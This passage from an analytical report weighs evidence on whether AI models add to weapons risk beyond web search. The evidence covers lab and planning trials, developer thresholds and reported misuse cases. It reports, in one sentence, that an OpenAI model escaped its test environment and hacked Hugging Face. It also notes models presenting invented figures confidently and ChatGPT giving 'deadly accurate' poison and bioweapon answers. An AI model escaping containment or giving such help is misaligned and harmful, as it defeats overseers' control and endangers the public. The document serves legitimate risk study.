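But a model can improve plans and still fall below the threshold, which requires an increase of ten percentage points. Experts gave the biological plans written with the model a 7% chance of delivering the weapon, so the increase could not have exceeded seven points, even if they had given the plans written with search no chance. If the plans written with search had scored 2%, the model would have more than tripled the chance without meeting the threshold.

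The sample size also limits the result. A comparison of 45 people who had the model with 92 who did not is likely to detect a difference only if it is about half a standard deviation or larger, and the Bonferroni correction raises that threshold. Amazon's rule suits a company that wants to avoid false alarms before it acts, but it suits the equivalence claim less well, because that claim requires evidence that the difference is close to zero. Someone making the claim would need to choose the largest difference too small to matter and show that the whole confidence interval lies below it.

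### Why the results differ

The studies use different scales, but most can be compared with the size requirement in Amazon's rule, a gain of at least 10% of the scale. The table does not cover the rule's other conditions.

| Study | Models | Difference with a model | Difference needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND teams | Summer 2023 | −0.22 points | 0.8 points |
| OpenAI, accuracy of experts | GPT-4 | +0.88 points | About 1 point |
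| OpenAI, accuracy of students | GPT-4 | +0.25 points | About 1 point |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, overall | Mostly early to mid-2025 | About +12 percentage points | 10 percentage points |
| Scale AI and SecureBio, with the paper | Mostly early to mid-2025 | −5 percentage points | 10 percentage points |

The studies disagree less on this measure than the headlines suggest. In OpenAI's study, which many readers took to show no effect, the experts' gain fell just short of what Amazon would call material. The study that reported "4.16 times" exceeded that threshold by about two percentage points. The upper end of RAND's confidence interval reaches the threshold, so its data are barely consistent with a material gain. Anthropic's trials can't be included in the table because the difference in percentage points can't be calculated from a ratio alone.

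Newer models probably explain part of the rise. Models from 2023 gave small or undetectable gains, while models from 2025 gave large gains on written questions. But the tasks changed along with the models, so these studies cannot separate the two effects. Anthropic's trials come closest because they tested two models on the same exercise. The more capable model, Opus 4, gave the larger gain, but with eight to ten people per condition, the difference could be due to chance.

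How much the same models help depends on the task. Scale AI and SecureBio's participants gained a great deal from their models on short questions but nothing measurable on the long task that came with a paper. Some of the short questions came from the Virology Capabilities Test, which excludes questions that its non-experts could answer by searching, so it will show more uplift than a task that mixes easy and hard steps.

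Scoring whole plans can hide improvement. If a plan needs ten independent correct steps and a person gets each one right half the time, about 1 plan in 1,000 will be entirely correct. If a model raises the rate to 60% per step, about 6 in 1,000 will be, a sixfold increase. An expert grading a few dozen plans would still fail almost all of them, with or without the model. None of RAND's plans reached the range that its experts called satisfactory. This may mean that planning was beyond the models, as the researchers concluded, but it also made a modest benefit hard to see. A sceptic can fairly answer that slightly improving a hopeless plan adds little risk.

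Who ran each study also matters. OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon tested their own models and had a commercial interest in finding little uplift, but Anthropic and Amazon both reported some. SecureBio exists to reduce biological risk and helped write several of the tests in its study, so it might have chosen tasks where models do well. Outsiders can check little of this directly. For example, participants in the Scale AI study agreed not to share the questions, because publishing them would spoil the tests.

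## Laboratory trials and hands-on skill

Participants in the planning studies did not have to carry out a plan. According to the skill-barrier claim, most attackers would fail at that stage because the hard part is work done by hand. This claim does not depend on whether the information is online. If a chatbot leaked a master glassblower's unpublished notebook, for example, the availability claim would be false, but a beginner with the notebook would still make lumps of glass. Similarly, the skill-barrier claim could be true of weapons even if a model gave out state secrets.

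The claim that beginners lack the hands-on skill for laboratory work takes different evidence to refute than the claim that AI models add nothing. Success by beginners weakens the first claim, even if they succeed just as often without a chatbot. A laboratory trial can therefore test both, because the control group's success rate shows how high the skill barrier is, and the difference between the groups shows how much a model lowers it.

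### What the historical record supports

The historical case rests on states and terrorist groups that had money, time and scientists but still struggled. Lentzos and colleagues argue that more of them would have succeeded if the work were simple. The usual example is the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody with them. In 1995 it released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing 14 people and severely injuring 50, according to Transformer. David Manheim, who founded the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, told Transformer that the cult had not worked out where or how to release the sarin. A better-planned attack could have killed hundreds of people, perhaps thousands.

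The cult's biological failures fit the skill-barrier claim. The subway attack fits it less well, because the cult had already made the chemical but lacked a good plan. Text from a chatbot can help with planning. Götting told Transformer that researchers understand this operational side of an attack less well than the laboratory side, which most evaluations test.

The record also doesn't show whether biological attacks are rare because most people who want to carry one out lack the skill or because hardly anyone wants to. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Almost everyone with the skill has no wish to use it for an attack.

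Defenders of the skill-barrier claim also have to show that written guidance cannot replace practice. Götting thinks it can replace some, because much of what experts call tacit knowledge is scattered facts that a model can collect. His SecureBio colleagues Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak go further in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (October 2026), arguing that the simplest route to misuse needs only foundational laboratory skills, so security professionals should not count on an attacker's inexperience. The article draws on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, but people who mastered the basics long ago may misjudge how hard beginners find them.

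### The Active Site trial

The largest public test of these arguments took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues ran it for the non-profit Active Site and recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half studied biology or a related science, so people with little laboratory experience could still know the subject. Each could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory.

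After four hours of training in using chatbots, 76 participants were randomly assigned to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet along with the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. These included o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added for the last two weeks. The models ran without safety classifiers, the separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content.

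The five tasks used harmless material to model the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers set a goal for each task but gave no method, so participants had to find one, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Participants could try each task as often as they liked. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: cell culture, cloning and virus production.

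| Task | Goal | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | Measure tiny volumes of liquid accurately | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | Keep human cells healthy over several generations | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | Assemble pieces of DNA correctly | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | Make a harmless virus that cannot copy itself unaided | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | Find how much of a genetic molecule a sample contains | 10% | 7% |
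| All three core tasks | | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people with models and five without completed the core tasks. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though the difference in cell culture is close (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who kept up their attendance, the cell culture gap was wider, with 80% succeeding with models and 63% without (p = 0.025). People with models also succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, and typically needed three attempts rather than four.

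These results are only suggestive. Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing several tasks because they regarded each as a separate skill. A Bonferroni correction for the four tasks after pipetting would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, and neither p-value would meet it.

The researchers also divided those four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The model group was ahead at 21 of them, all but the final step of cloning. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has already passed the first four, so a few early successes can keep a group ahead through the later steps. In a statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps, the probability that chatbots helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

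The researchers also pooled all five tasks in one analysis, which lets the results of each task inform the estimates for the others and allows for differences in skill between people. They estimated that a novice with models is 1.42 times as likely to complete a typical task as one without, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The interval includes 1, which would mean no effect, but the analysis gave an 86% probability that the true figure is above 1. This analysis deserves less weight than the main comparison, which the researchers had registered in advance, because they added it only after few people had finished the tasks.

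### How to read the result

The model may have made a difference even though the trial found no significant one. If two more people in the model group had finished, that group would have led by six to five. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary of the trial, acknowledges that one or two lucky participants could change the main result.

The trial had too little statistical power to reliably detect a moderate effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to complete the core tasks, but few participants finished. They estimate that the trial therefore had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Its failure to detect a doubling is weak evidence that models had no such effect.

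The result still limits how large the effect is likely to be. The 95% interval for the difference in completing the core tasks runs from about 10 percentage points worse with models to 7 points better. By the 10-point standard of Amazon's planning study, models gave no material uplift on these tasks. But the interval includes a rise from 6.6% to 13%, which would double the number of people who could do the work. It excludes a fivefold increase.

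Most experts had expected models to help more. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, describes a survey of 77 people before the results came out: 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions. The median forecast was that 12% of trial participants would complete the core tasks with the internet alone and 27% with models.

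The forecasters' second figure, 27%, was clearly too high. Four successes among 77 people are compatible with a true rate of roughly 2% to 13%. Their forecasts also imply that models multiply the success rate by 2.25. That falls within the trial's interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62, so they were not clearly wrong about how much models help in relative terms.

The virologists made the least accurate forecasts, with medians of 30% without models and 40% with them. These experts greatly overestimated how many beginners could do the work, which is a reason to be cautious about Jia and colleagues' confidence. However, the subgroups were small, and the trial's tasks may differ from the simple route Jia and colleagues have in mind.

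After learning the results, 65 of the forecasters reconsidered the chance that people would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision seems right, because the trial ruled out a very large effect but provided little evidence about a moderate one.

### What the trial says about the skill barrier

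About 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks, whichever group they were in. This result matches the skill-barrier claim's prediction and is the best experimental evidence for the claim so far.

Scientists usually learn from a mentor how to keep a cell culture sterile and how to tell by eye whether the cells are healthy, but more than half of the internet-only group managed the cell culture task without one. Hong and colleagues think this challenges the assumption that the task would be difficult because it depends on tacit knowledge.

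YouTube may be part of the reason, since both groups named it as their most helpful resource. A video can show how to hold an instrument, which is hard to explain in text. This supports the equivalence claim, because YouTube is public and even people with the best chatbots of the time preferred it. It also somewhat weakens the skill-barrier claim, because it suggests that some hands-on skill is available online. The faster progress in cell culture counts against the equivalence claim, since both groups could watch the same videos and the one with chatbots still finished sooner.

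A real project would be harder than the trial in some ways. Participants did not have to buy materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks into one continuous process, and the researchers had simplified some of the work, especially the cloning. A real project would be easier in other ways, because participants could not study at home or ask anyone for help, and they had 156 hours, whereas an attacker might spend a year. These differences affect how many people would succeed, but it is much less obvious whether they make a chatbot more or less useful. A longer trial might have let the internet group catch up in cell culture, or let the model group turn its head start into finished viruses.

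### Two smaller trials

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, reports a pilot study with ten of the laboratory's employees, none of whom had worked at a biology bench. Over three days, they had to get bacteria to take up a gene and make a harmless protein related to insulin. Five could use the internet, and the other five could use both the internet and OpenAI's o1 model.

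On the first attempt, three of the five people with o1 finished, compared with one of the five without. After a second attempt, four with o1 and three without had finished. Chemical analysis confirmed the protein in samples from three people with o1 and two without. If the model made no difference, its users would still lead by at least one person in the final totals about half the time by chance.

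Experts also helped anyone who got stuck. They tried not to give away the next step, but their help probably raised the success rate in both groups, which makes it harder to tell what the chatbot contributed. For this reason, Romero-Severson and colleagues warn against taking the control group's success at face value. They consider the results consistent with uplift but too few to measure it.

The study's observations are more informative than its totals. An early version used a ChatGPT model that could see and speak, which the researchers hoped would suit beginners better than text. Volunteers found it distracting, and it kept telling them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The text-based o1 seemed to solve that problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed them down.

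Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that studies like theirs should focus on describing in detail where a model helps or misleads people, rather than on reaching statistical significance. They are right that a count of successes would not have revealed the red button. But even with close observation, ten people are too few to put a useful limit on the size of the effect.

Anthropic ran an even smaller trial in 2024, with eight people doing basic laboratory work. Some had a version of Claude, and the others had only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports no sign of uplift. But both groups did surprisingly well, which the company took as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of an obstacle than many had suggested.

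Anthropic's trial and Active Site's core tasks therefore showed no uplift for different reasons. Nearly everyone in Anthropic's trial could do the task, so a chatbot had almost no failures to prevent. Almost nobody could complete Active Site's core tasks, so even a helpful chatbot may have produced too few extra successes to notice. Both trials weakly support the equivalence claim for the tasks they used, but only Active Site's result supports the skill-barrier claim, and Anthropic's counts against it. Romero-Severson and colleagues want future studies to choose tasks that few people can complete without AI, or to make easy tasks harder by limiting time or mislabelling samples. That would leave more failures for a chatbot to prevent, but the tasks can then be so hard that, as in Active Site's trial, too few people succeed for a benefit to show.

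### Why written tests and laboratory trials disagree

By mid-2025, o3 outscored most virologists on questions about laboratory problems. In the study by Scale AI and SecureBio, which involved no laboratory work, using models raised novices' odds of answering correctly about fourfold. But models of the same generation made no detectable difference to how many novices completed Active Site's core tasks.

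The simplest explanation is that the models were often wrong, as o3 was on more than half of the Virology Capabilities Test. In Active Site's cloning task, the models frequently gave incorrect DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with models first requested materials sooner than the internet group, but they were no quicker to request the right ones. Joe Torres, one of the trial's leaders, said in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong".

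Researchers from SecureBio and RAND later reviewed the participants' conversations and report that the models frequently gave incorrect advice (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, November 2026). A lack of tacit knowledge was therefore not the only thing holding novices back. Someone who orders the wrong DNA because a chatbot recommended it fails because of bad information, whatever their manual skill. Some of the failures that appear to support the skill-barrier claim may instead be due to errors by mid-2025 models.

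Better models could remove that obstacle. In an illustration published with the analysis, a mid-2025 model recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong way to join them, while a 2026 model gets both right. But newer models still make mistakes in routine laboratory planning. *BenchBench-Protocol* (Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 149 changes scientists had to make to published methods during real experiments. Claude Opus 5 earned 59.2% of the available marks, and the others earned between 34% and 47%. These scores suggest that a novice following the best model's advice would still go wrong quite often, though a lost mark does not always mean a failed experiment.

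Another explanation is that novices did not use the models well, perhaps because they left out details that a written test would have supplied. In the Active Site trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. In an essay published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's authors suggests that many people are slow to learn how to use AI well, and that outside developers can take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. In both cases, a short trial would underestimate how much a model can eventually help people.

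The trial gives this explanation only limited support. People who used the chatbots more did not do significantly better at cell culture, and neither did people who uploaded more images. More practice with chatbots might still help, but using them more did not seem to. Between the second week and the eighth, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that a chatbot would have helped.

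If the skill-barrier claim is right, the failures came from a lack of manual skill, which written tests do not measure. But the trial did not separate clumsy work from bad instructions. Researchers could do so by giving a third group a correct method and the right materials. If most of that group still failed, the obstacle would be manual skill rather than the quality of the advice.

### No published trial with newer models

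Nobody has published a laboratory trial of novices using models released in 2026. The Active Site trial is still the best evidence on hands-on work, but it tested models from mid-2025, and four new frontier models were released while it was running. According to METR, the trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year of full-time work, whereas a company usually has only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. METR proposes running similar trials about twice a year to check whether the quicker written tests are reliable. Active Site says it is committed to repeating its study.

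Parry and colleagues asked their forecasters to predict the results of a repeat trial. The median forecast was that 7% of people with models would complete the core tasks in 2026 and 11% in 2030. The same forecasters had guessed far too high the first time and may have overcorrected after seeing the results. The slow progress they now predict makes sense if most people failed in 2025 because they lacked manual skill, but the success rate could rise much faster if the main obstacle was bad advice.

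## Differences between users and between fields

Nearly everyone in the laboratory trials was a beginner, so the results are a poor guide to how much a chatbot helps someone who already has bench skills. The same model can help one person a great deal and another not at all. For example, the score of a Bach fugue is free online. The equivalence claim is true for a person who has never touched a piano, who can't play the fugue however good the advice. It is false for a pianist who reads music slowly and may learn the piece weeks sooner if a chatbot suggests fingerings. It is also false for a concert pianist, who doesn't need the fingerings but could have a chatbot compare forty editions in an afternoon.

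### Four kinds of user

An untrained person can find an overview of most weapons online, but much of the detail is in papers they can't follow. A model can explain those papers, and novices in Scale AI and SecureBio's study did far better on written questions with models than without. But about 94% of Active Site's participants failed the core laboratory tasks, with or without chatbots. Models also help untrained people less than experts. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5, a model the company released only to vetted partners, expert reviewers report that the model's protocols stayed superficial until an expert refined them. The model also carried out plans after detecting flaws in them. An untrained user couldn't refine the protocols and probably wouldn't notice the flaws.

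Someone with an undergraduate science degree can read many of the papers and has probably done some laboratory work. They can find the general method in public sources. A model could teach them subjects their degree left out and help when an experiment fails. OpenAI and Anthropic both set a threshold for dangerous capability at about this level. OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which BGR quoted in June 2025, concerns "novice actors with basic relevant training". Anthropic's lower threshold, CB-1, concerns people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate degree in science or engineering.

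A trained biologist already has the vocabulary, access to journals and manual skill, so a model's explanations are worth less to them than to a novice. It can still offer speed and knowledge of other specialities. Palacios and Kuhn were both thinking of experienced people when they warned about chatbots. Kuhn told The New York Times that a major problem for such people is "not necessarily making the virus but turning it into a weapon". A virologist may know little about that, so even public information on it could be new to them.

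Anthropic paired six biologists who had doctorates with people skilled at using language models, and gave each pair 16 hours to use Mythos 5 to design a way of protecting rice from a hypothetical engineered fungus. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs on both scientific quality and feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But every pair used the model, so nobody knows whether the specialists would have won without it. With only six pairs, the result could also be due to chance. If all six had been equally good, at least two generalist pairs would still have beaten every specialist pair one time in five.

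Independent experts estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. There was no control group, so this is only their opinion, but the estimate would have to be very wrong for the model to have saved no time.

In an Anthropic exercise on novel chemical weapons, seven chemists with doctorates used the model and three had only the internet. The company reports "significant uplift" but gives no scores for either group. It calls these chemists non-experts, presumably because they did not specialise in weapons, but they were not novices in the sense used by Active Site or Scale AI.

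Biologists at SecureBio reached a similar view of GPT-5.6 Sol, another company's model, which OpenAI let them test with its content filters switched off. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes "meaningful expert uplift" on tasks that could serve peaceful or harmful ends, though a person still had to guide the model because its judgement was limited. The model scored 68% on a test of niche knowledge that only a handful of specialists hold, higher than any human expert. A trained biologist can look up any one of these facts if it is in print, but can't know every narrow speciality well enough to realise which fact is relevant.

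A well-resourced group, such as a state weapons programme, can hire specialists and repeat failed experiments for years. Web search is too low a baseline for such a group, because public sources are only a small part of what it has. A model could save the group's staff time, or do the work of a rare expert it couldn't recruit. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" and could materially increase an expert team's chance of developing a novel biological weapon.

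Part of Anthropic's evidence came from five teams, each with a biologist, an operations specialist and an experienced user of language models. The teams resembled RAND's 2023 planning teams, but there was no control group. They reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, though every plan still had critical gaps. Anthropic also found that the model reliably recombined and extended published knowledge but rarely produced anything reviewers considered new. The company therefore largely accepts the availability claim but rejects the equivalence claim for users who already have the most expertise.

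Experts disagree about whether novices or skilled people are the greater worry. Dozens told The New York Times that AI was one of several advances that had increased the risk by expanding the pool of people who could cause harm. Suppose a model raises the chance of finishing a difficult task from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 for untrained people, and from 10% to 15% for trained ones. The untrained group has the larger uplift as a ratio, but the trained group has the larger uplift in percentage points, so one extra success would take 10,000 untrained people or only 20 trained ones. Which group adds more risk depends on how many people in each would try, and nobody has a good count.

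### What the developers concluded

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model has CB-1 capabilities if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain a known type of weapon and deploy it, with potentially catastrophic results. It has CB-2 capabilities if it can replace the rare experts whom even a well-resourced team would need to develop a new type.

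In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, mainly because it was poor at coming up with new ideas and tended to go along with flawed plans, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic reached the same two conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, in the latter case "with some uncertainty". But in June it had judged that the less capable Claude Sonnet 5 gave only limited uplift to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons. The equivalence claim can therefore be nearly true of one model and false of another that the same company released in the same month.

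OpenAI has also acted without proof. In July 2025 it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. A month earlier, according to BGR, OpenAI had placed o3 below the High threshold. This was the model that outscored 94% of virologists, so OpenAI evidently did not think expert answers alone amounted to meaningful help for novices. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model from September 2026, announces the company's highest rating, Critical, for cybersecurity. None of the overview's seven main points concerns biology.

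These are the developers' judgements about their own products, and a classification is weaker evidence about the equivalence claim than it may appear. Anthropic defines CB-1 by whether a model helps, without specifying whether the help must exceed what a search engine offers. It also wrote that it would class Mythos 5 as CB-1 "by default without compelling evidence to the contrary". The blogger 1a3orn wanted critics of open models to prove that the models add something. Anthropic puts the burden of proof on the other side, which is reasonable for a company deciding on safeguards, but it means that a CB-1 label doesn't show that anyone measured uplift.

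Outsiders can check some of this reasoning. In its review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR noted that the newest automated test it knew of for CB-2 dated from May 2026, before even Mythos 5. But reviewers depend heavily on what Anthropic publishes. Anthropic itself could not check whether the biological designs from its tests would work, because nobody had made them.

### Poisons, pathogens, radiation and computers

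| Field | Published information | What remains difficult | What a model could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple poisons and explosives | Plentiful | Making something that harms many people | Answers to follow-up questions |
| Pathogens | Scattered through technical papers | Many steps of laboratory work | Explanation, planning and troubleshooting |
| Radiological devices | Textbook physics | Getting guarded material | Planning |
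| Computer intrusion | Plentiful for known flaws | Breaking into well-defended systems | The work itself |

The availability claim is strongest for simple poisons and explosives. *From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) cites an Indian research institute's count of more than 40 plots and incidents involving ricin since the late 1970s. Chatbots did not exist for most of that time. None of the incidents caused mass casualties, because the people involved generally made crude, impure preparations.

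Instructions may never have been the obstacle. If people had them and still made mistakes, a chatbot that could correct those mistakes would add something, but nobody has shown that one could. Amazon found no material uplift in its chemical scenario. Anthropic's chemical experts rated Mythos 5's help at or near a specialist's level, higher than its typical rating in biology, but they also found arithmetic errors. The model presented invented figures as confidently as those it had looked up. Most of this research concerns attacks on many people, and poisoning one relative is much easier.

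Work with pathogens has more steps where people can fail without a model's help. In Anthropic's test of designing DNA that assembles correctly and evades screening, Mythos 5 succeeded for two of ten pathogens on at least one screening method. The five planning teams reported the most help with delivering a biological agent and the least with acquiring and producing it. This pattern fits both Kuhn's concern about skilled people, who can already do the production, and the skill-barrier claim about everyone else, but it comes from the teams' own impressions of written plans.

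Amazon found material uplift in only one field, radiological devices, and in a version of its model that it did not release. This may seem odd, since Alexe notes that facilities normally keep hazardous materials under physical protection and access controls. One possible explanation is that someone who already has the radioactive material needs less laboratory skill than someone growing a virus, so more of the remaining work is planning, which a chatbot can help with. Amazon's study did not test this. If this explanation is right, obtaining the material is the main barrier, and better plans would be of little use without it.

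Computer intrusion differs from the other three because a model can both describe an attack and carry it out. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold by devising and carrying out a complete new attack on a well-defended target, "given only a high level desired goal". OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The Decoder reports that another OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026.

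The argument that novices would still lack the skill to carry out an attack is weak in cybersecurity, because the model supplies that skill. Whether the information is public also matters less, since a person with a search engine can read about a known flaw but still has to write the attack. However, a novice using a model must get past its refusals and the company's monitoring, and defenders can use the same models to find flaws first.

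Biology could come to resemble computer intrusion if machines did more of the laboratory work. GPT-5.6 Sol did well on a group of SecureBio tests that included writing code for a laboratory robot. The New York Times notes that scientists can also send parts of their work to private laboratories. A person who relied on robots or contractors would need less manual skill, but would have to get access to the robots or get orders past the contractors' checks.

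### Recorded cases

In January 2025 a soldier blew up a vehicle loaded with fireworks and fuel outside a Las Vegas hotel, and police said he had used ChatGPT while planning it. OpenAI replied that the chatbot had given him public information, which is plausible because fireworks and fuel are ordinary goods and much has been written about both. But that doesn't settle whether he would have found the same information, or found it as quickly, with a search engine.

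A year after the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, Florida was investigating OpenAI over it. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) cites the case as an example of the "general advice and encouragement" that chatbots have allegedly given to people who did harm. If a chatbot did encourage the gunman, the online availability of the facts in its answers would be no defence, because encouragement isn't a fact he could have looked up. He might have found encouragement on a forum, though, so the equivalence claim could still be true. Shooting people also takes little technical information, so it is plausible that a chatbot added nothing to that part of the case.

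Pearl also describes a New York Times report that members of the Islamist group Boko Haram asked a chatbot how to modify motorcycles for jumping, practised a great deal, and then used the motorcycles in an attack. He comments that a reputable book would probably have helped them too. This is the simplest form of the equivalence claim. It may be right, but it assumes that they would have obtained the right book, understood it and applied it to their own motorcycles.

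The largest set of cases comes from a Wall Street Journal report of July 2026. According to Pearl's summary, hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT how to make poisons and biological weapons. Experts later reviewed the conversations and judged some answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI employees described some of the instructions as simple enough for a high school biology student, according to The Decoder. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions were about poisons, for which public instructions are easiest to find. But Herald Business reports that ChatGPT also answered a question about engineering measles to resist its vaccine. If that answer contained a workable new design, the design may not have been available online.

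Summaries of the report differ on how often ChatGPT helped. Business Today's *OpenAI's GPT 5 was labelled a high risk AI model* says OpenAI's systems blocked most of the requests. A Romanian summary, Antena 3's *WSJ*, describes models that worked largely without restrictions and answered patiently. Antena 3 also reports that one user who received detailed instructions for ricin later told the chatbot of a plan to kill their parents, and that OpenAI suspended the account without telling the police. That case is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement to the Journal that it refers credible, real-world dangers to law enforcement.

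In these summaries, OpenAI responds by pointing to its safeguards, not by arguing that the information was already public. Herald Business reports that the company's spokesperson told the Journal that its safety measures had become "significantly stronger" and that it trains its models to refuse harmful requests. This answers the charge that ChatGPT gave dangerous help better than an appeal to public sources would, but it doesn't show whether the help exceeded what a search would have found. The experts' verdict doesn't show this either, because a deadly accurate answer could also be found in a library.

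None of these cases can settle the equivalence claim, because nobody can observe what the same person would have done with search alone. Suppose 100 people ask a chatbot how to weave a new seat for a cane chair, and 30 succeed. The uplift is zero if 30 would also have succeeded with a search engine, and 20 percentage points if only 10 would have, but the chat logs would be the same in both cases. OpenAI's count of hundreds is also limited to people who asked ChatGPT and whose questions came to the company's attention. It can't be compared with the number who asked a search engine or gave up.

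Investigators could learn a little more from the order of events. If someone searched for weeks without success and then made rapid progress with a chatbot, that would suggest the chatbot helped, although the person might have been about to succeed anyway. The doctor in Gujarat reportedly used both search engines and a chatbot, but Alexe does not say what he learned from each.

Comparing the number of attacks before and after chatbots became common would avoid guessing about individuals, but attacks are too rare for a useful comparison. The New York Times puts the number of biological attacks since 1970 at a few dozen. If there were 36, that is about two every three years. Even if chatbots doubled that rate, telling the increase from chance would probably take well over a decade of records, and the increase could have other causes, such as cheaper synthetic DNA.

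## Added risk as a condition for restricting models

Companies and legislators have written versions of premise 4, that only added risk justifies restricting a model, into their rules. Each version compares the model with a baseline, and the choice of baseline can determine whether the model counts as dangerous.

### Comparisons in company policies

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) promised stricter safeguards for any model that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse. It measured the increase against the existing risk from resources such as search engines and textbooks, which Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* calls "non-AI baselines". A footnote excluded other companies' language models from the baseline to avoid a race to the bottom. But if dangerous information became more widely available in other ways, Anthropic could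 relax a model's safeguards.

Anthropic estimated that Claude 2, its best model at the time, sometimes gave information about catastrophic misuse that people could not easily find elsewhere. But it argued that these answers were too unreliable to add much risk.

Anthropic changed its position on risk from competitors' models when it rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. In 2023 it had written that the danger from other language models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours" to be dangerous. The version in force since July 2026 allows the company to argue that its models add relatively little to the risk that other AI systems unavoidably pose. Anthropic reasons that if one careful company paused while the rest carried on, the least careful would set the pace of development.

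If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic relies partly on this argument to go ahead, the policy requires it to publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to alert the public. If the argument is a major factor in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to govern the company, must also approve. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic will keep at least its current safeguards on models that reach its chemical and biological thresholds, whatever other companies do.

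The lower of those thresholds includes no comparison, and the higher one used to have none either. It covered any model that could "significantly help" threat actors such as expert-backed teams. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic conceded in April 2026 that many models already met that wording, taken at face value. Anthropic (2026) revised the threshold in May. A model now meets it if a well-resourced team could use the model to do work that would otherwise require one of a few hundred leading specialists, where "otherwise" means in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

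OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses an earlier baseline. A model reaches the High level in biology and chemistry if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". OpenAI also tracks a type of danger only if it is "net new", meaning people could not already cause the same outcome without frontier AI. The comparison covers who could cause the outcome and at what cost, so a harm that experts could always cause may be net new if a model brings it within reach of novices. A company applying this test could not dismiss a danger merely because the information was public.

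A separate section of the framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if another developer releases a similarly dangerous system without such safeguards. OpenAI would have to announce the change and remain more protective than that developer. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new version of the framework was on its way. OpenAI still cited the existing version when it rated GPT-6 Astra on 1 September.

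A fixed date stops the baseline from rising whenever a competitor releases a better chatbot, but it also leaves out ordinary publications from later years. Suppose a baking site published a complete and clear guide to sourdough in 2024, and a chatbot merely repeats it. The chatbot would count as a great help compared with the tools of 2021, even though it adds nothing to what a search engine finds today. Anthropic's 2023 wording handles this case better because it let the baseline rise with public information but not with rival models. A fixed date also becomes harder to test against, because researchers can block chatbots and AI search summaries but can't easily give a control group the web of 2021.

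### Public information in law

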